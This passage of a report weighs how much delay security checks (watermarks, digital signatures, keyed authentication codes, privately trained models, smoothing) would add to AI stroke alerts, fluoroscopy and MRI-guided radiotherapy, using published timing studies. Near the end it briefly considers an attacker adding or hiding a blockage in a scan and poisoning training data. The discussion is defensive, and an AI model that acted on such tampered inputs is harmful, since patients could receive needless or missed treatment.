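After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the alerts shortened the time from CT to thrombectomy by 9.8 minutes and the time from arrival by 11.2 minutes. The small change in time to the drug was not statistically significant.

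Brendan Kelly, a radiologist who spoke in the same ECR session as Cuocolo, warned that cloud delays can be a problem in acute stroke imaging. According to MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Do No Harm* (2026), he recommended keeping urgent processes on local computers. The Houston result shows that a cloud system can still speed up treatment overall, although a slow or broken connection would be more serious for a cloud system than for a local one.

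Temmen, Becks and colleagues (2023), in *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow*, timed the individual scans at a Dutch hospital with different software:

| Scan | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CT | 65 s | 69 s |
| CT angiogram | 60 s | 395 s |
| Perfusion scan | 196 s | 243 to 349 s, depending on experience |

Running all three software steps in sequence would take a little over five minutes. The software was faster than the radiologists but found only 12 of 23 large blockages (52%), while the radiologists found 87% on average. A radiologist therefore still has to check the scans, which reduces the time saved. The comparison is rough because the software and the radiologists worked on different patients.

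Other studies found faster treatment with AI alerts. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 15,595 patients, found shorter times from CT angiogram to treatment and from arrival to thrombectomy. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes a study by Field and colleagues in which transfers from smaller hospitals became 37 minutes faster. That study compared patients before and after the software was introduced, so other improvements may explain part of the gain. The Houston trial reduced this problem by starting the alerts at different times in different hospitals, mostly in random order.

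The trial does not reliably show how much harm each minute of delay causes. Deaths fell from 31% to 13% after the alerts began, but the share of patients who regained their independence did not change significantly. Eleven minutes seems too short to explain such a large fall in deaths, and the patients treated later also had slightly less brain damage on their first CT scans. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues still describe the benefit of thrombectomy as dependent on time, so even a short delay needs a good reason.

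### Adding a check to the stroke pathway

The next table gives an illustrative calculation for a 500-slice CT scan. The last column compares the time on one processor with the 72 minutes between CT and thrombectomy in the Houston trial. The 2.8-second row uses the fastest reading time from Mohamed and colleagues.

| Time per slice | One processor | 16 processors, ideally | Share of 72 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
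| 20 ms | 10 s | 0.6 s | 0.2% |
| 200 ms | 100 s | 6.3 s | 2.3% |
| 2.8 s | 23 min | 88 s | 32% |

If the hospital waited for the check to finish before sending the scan for analysis, a 10-second check would cancel out less than 2% of the 9.8 minutes that the alerts saved. A 100-second check would cancel out about 17%, which is a good reason to use more processors. The longer check would also take up about 6% of the 28-minute wait for the clot-dissolving drug.

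On one processor, the slow watermark would add more time than the alerts save. The delay could be even longer in practice, because Mohamed and colleagues timed images of 256 × 256 pixels, and a 512 × 512 slice has four times as many pixels. If the time grew in proportion, reading the marks in 500 slices would take about 93 minutes, which is longer than the wait between CT and thrombectomy. With 16 processors, it would still take almost six minutes.

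The figures for 16 processors assume that the work divides perfectly. In practice, processors may have to wait for a shared disk or network connection. The time also depends on the number and format of the files. To shorten transfer and processing, Temmen and colleagues suggest using slices of 1.0 mm instead of 0.5 mm for perfusion scans, and the enhanced DICOM format, which can hold many slices in one file. Thicker slices would also roughly halve the number of watermark checks.

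A false alarm could cause a much longer delay than the check itself. Suppose one scan in 1,000 fails the check because a computer has the wrong key, and staff need ten minutes to confirm that the scan is genuine. The average delay is 0.6 seconds, but the affected patient waits ten minutes. Hospitals that send stroke patients to each other therefore need to exchange and test their keys in advance.

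These estimates combine separate experiments. Mohamed and colleagues, Lee and Cho, and Zhu and colleagues timed their watermarks in laboratory tests. The Houston trial measured a working stroke pathway but did not test watermarks, signatures or private training. A hospital would need to measure the full delay on its own network, including failed checks, before relying on these estimates.

### Live imaging

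Fluoroscopy is live X-ray video that doctors use to guide instruments inside the body, including the tube in a thrombectomy. At 15 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 67 milliseconds. If a single processor takes longer than that per frame, it falls further behind with each one.

Sharing the frames among several processors can keep up the frame rate but does not remove the delay. For example, three processors that each need 150 milliseconds per frame can together handle 20 frames a second. The video looks smooth, but the doctor sees every movement 150 milliseconds later than without the extra processing.

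The next table gives rough estimates for one processor. The estimate for a keyed authentication code, like the one Alsalem used for sensor readings, assumes a 1,024 × 1,024 frame with two bytes per pixel and a speed of 500 MB a second. The smoothing estimate assumes that each model takes 5 milliseconds.

| Defence | Extra time per frame | Fits within 67 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Privately trained model | Practically none | Yes |
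| Keyed code, computed and checked | About 8 ms | Yes |
| PhaseMark, added and read | 192 ms | No |
| Mohamed and colleagues' watermark, added and read | About 6 s | No |
| Smoothing with 1,000 models | About 5 s | No |

A keyed code therefore suits fluoroscopy best, provided that the rest of the processing leaves 8 milliseconds to spare. The code can also cover a frame counter, as in Alsalem's scheme, to detect replayed frames. The hospital has to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. Hiding a single frame leaves a brief gap, but a wrong key would make every check fail, and hiding every frame would leave the doctor without a picture during a procedure. Showing the frames with a clear warning may be safer.

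In MRI-guided radiotherapy, the machine takes images during treatment and can stop the beam if the tumour moves out of position. The important figure is the total delay between the tumour's movement and the beam's response, including the time to take the image, locate the tumour and switch off the beam. Any security check uses up part of the time allowed for these steps.

If a tumour moves at 10 mm a second as the patient breathes, it will move another 0.2 mm before the beam responds if a check takes 20 milliseconds, and 2 mm if the check takes 200 milliseconds. Private training adds nothing to this delay and a keyed code should add little, but a slow watermark or a vote among 1,000 models would be unsuitable.

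### What can run before or after the urgent read

A hospital can do much of the security work, such as training its models and distributing its keys, before any patient arrives. During the scan, the workstation can hash each slice as soon as it is ready, so little work remains when the scan ends.

The receiving computer can check the signature while the AI software analyses the scan. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* proposes a similar overlap in stroke care. Its software looks for signs of a clot on the plain CT so that staff can start preparing for a thrombectomy before the angiogram is ready.

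If the check runs in parallel, an alert may go out before the software has verified that the scan is genuine. If an attacker has added a false blockage, the team may start preparing for an unnecessary procedure, but a quick check will stop them before it begins. If an attacker has hidden a real blockage, the check must finish before the team decides that the patient does not need treatment.

The hospital can wait until after the diagnosis to add a robust watermark to the archived copy, create a zero-watermark key and complete the provenance record. It can compute the dataset hash and look for signs of poisoning later, when it builds a training dataset.

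A reversible watermark is harder to fit into urgent care because adding and removing it both delay the diagnosis. For urgent scans, the hospital can instead digitally sign the original, send it unmarked, and watermark the archived copy later. It should check the signature again just before adding the watermark, in case someone has altered the scan.
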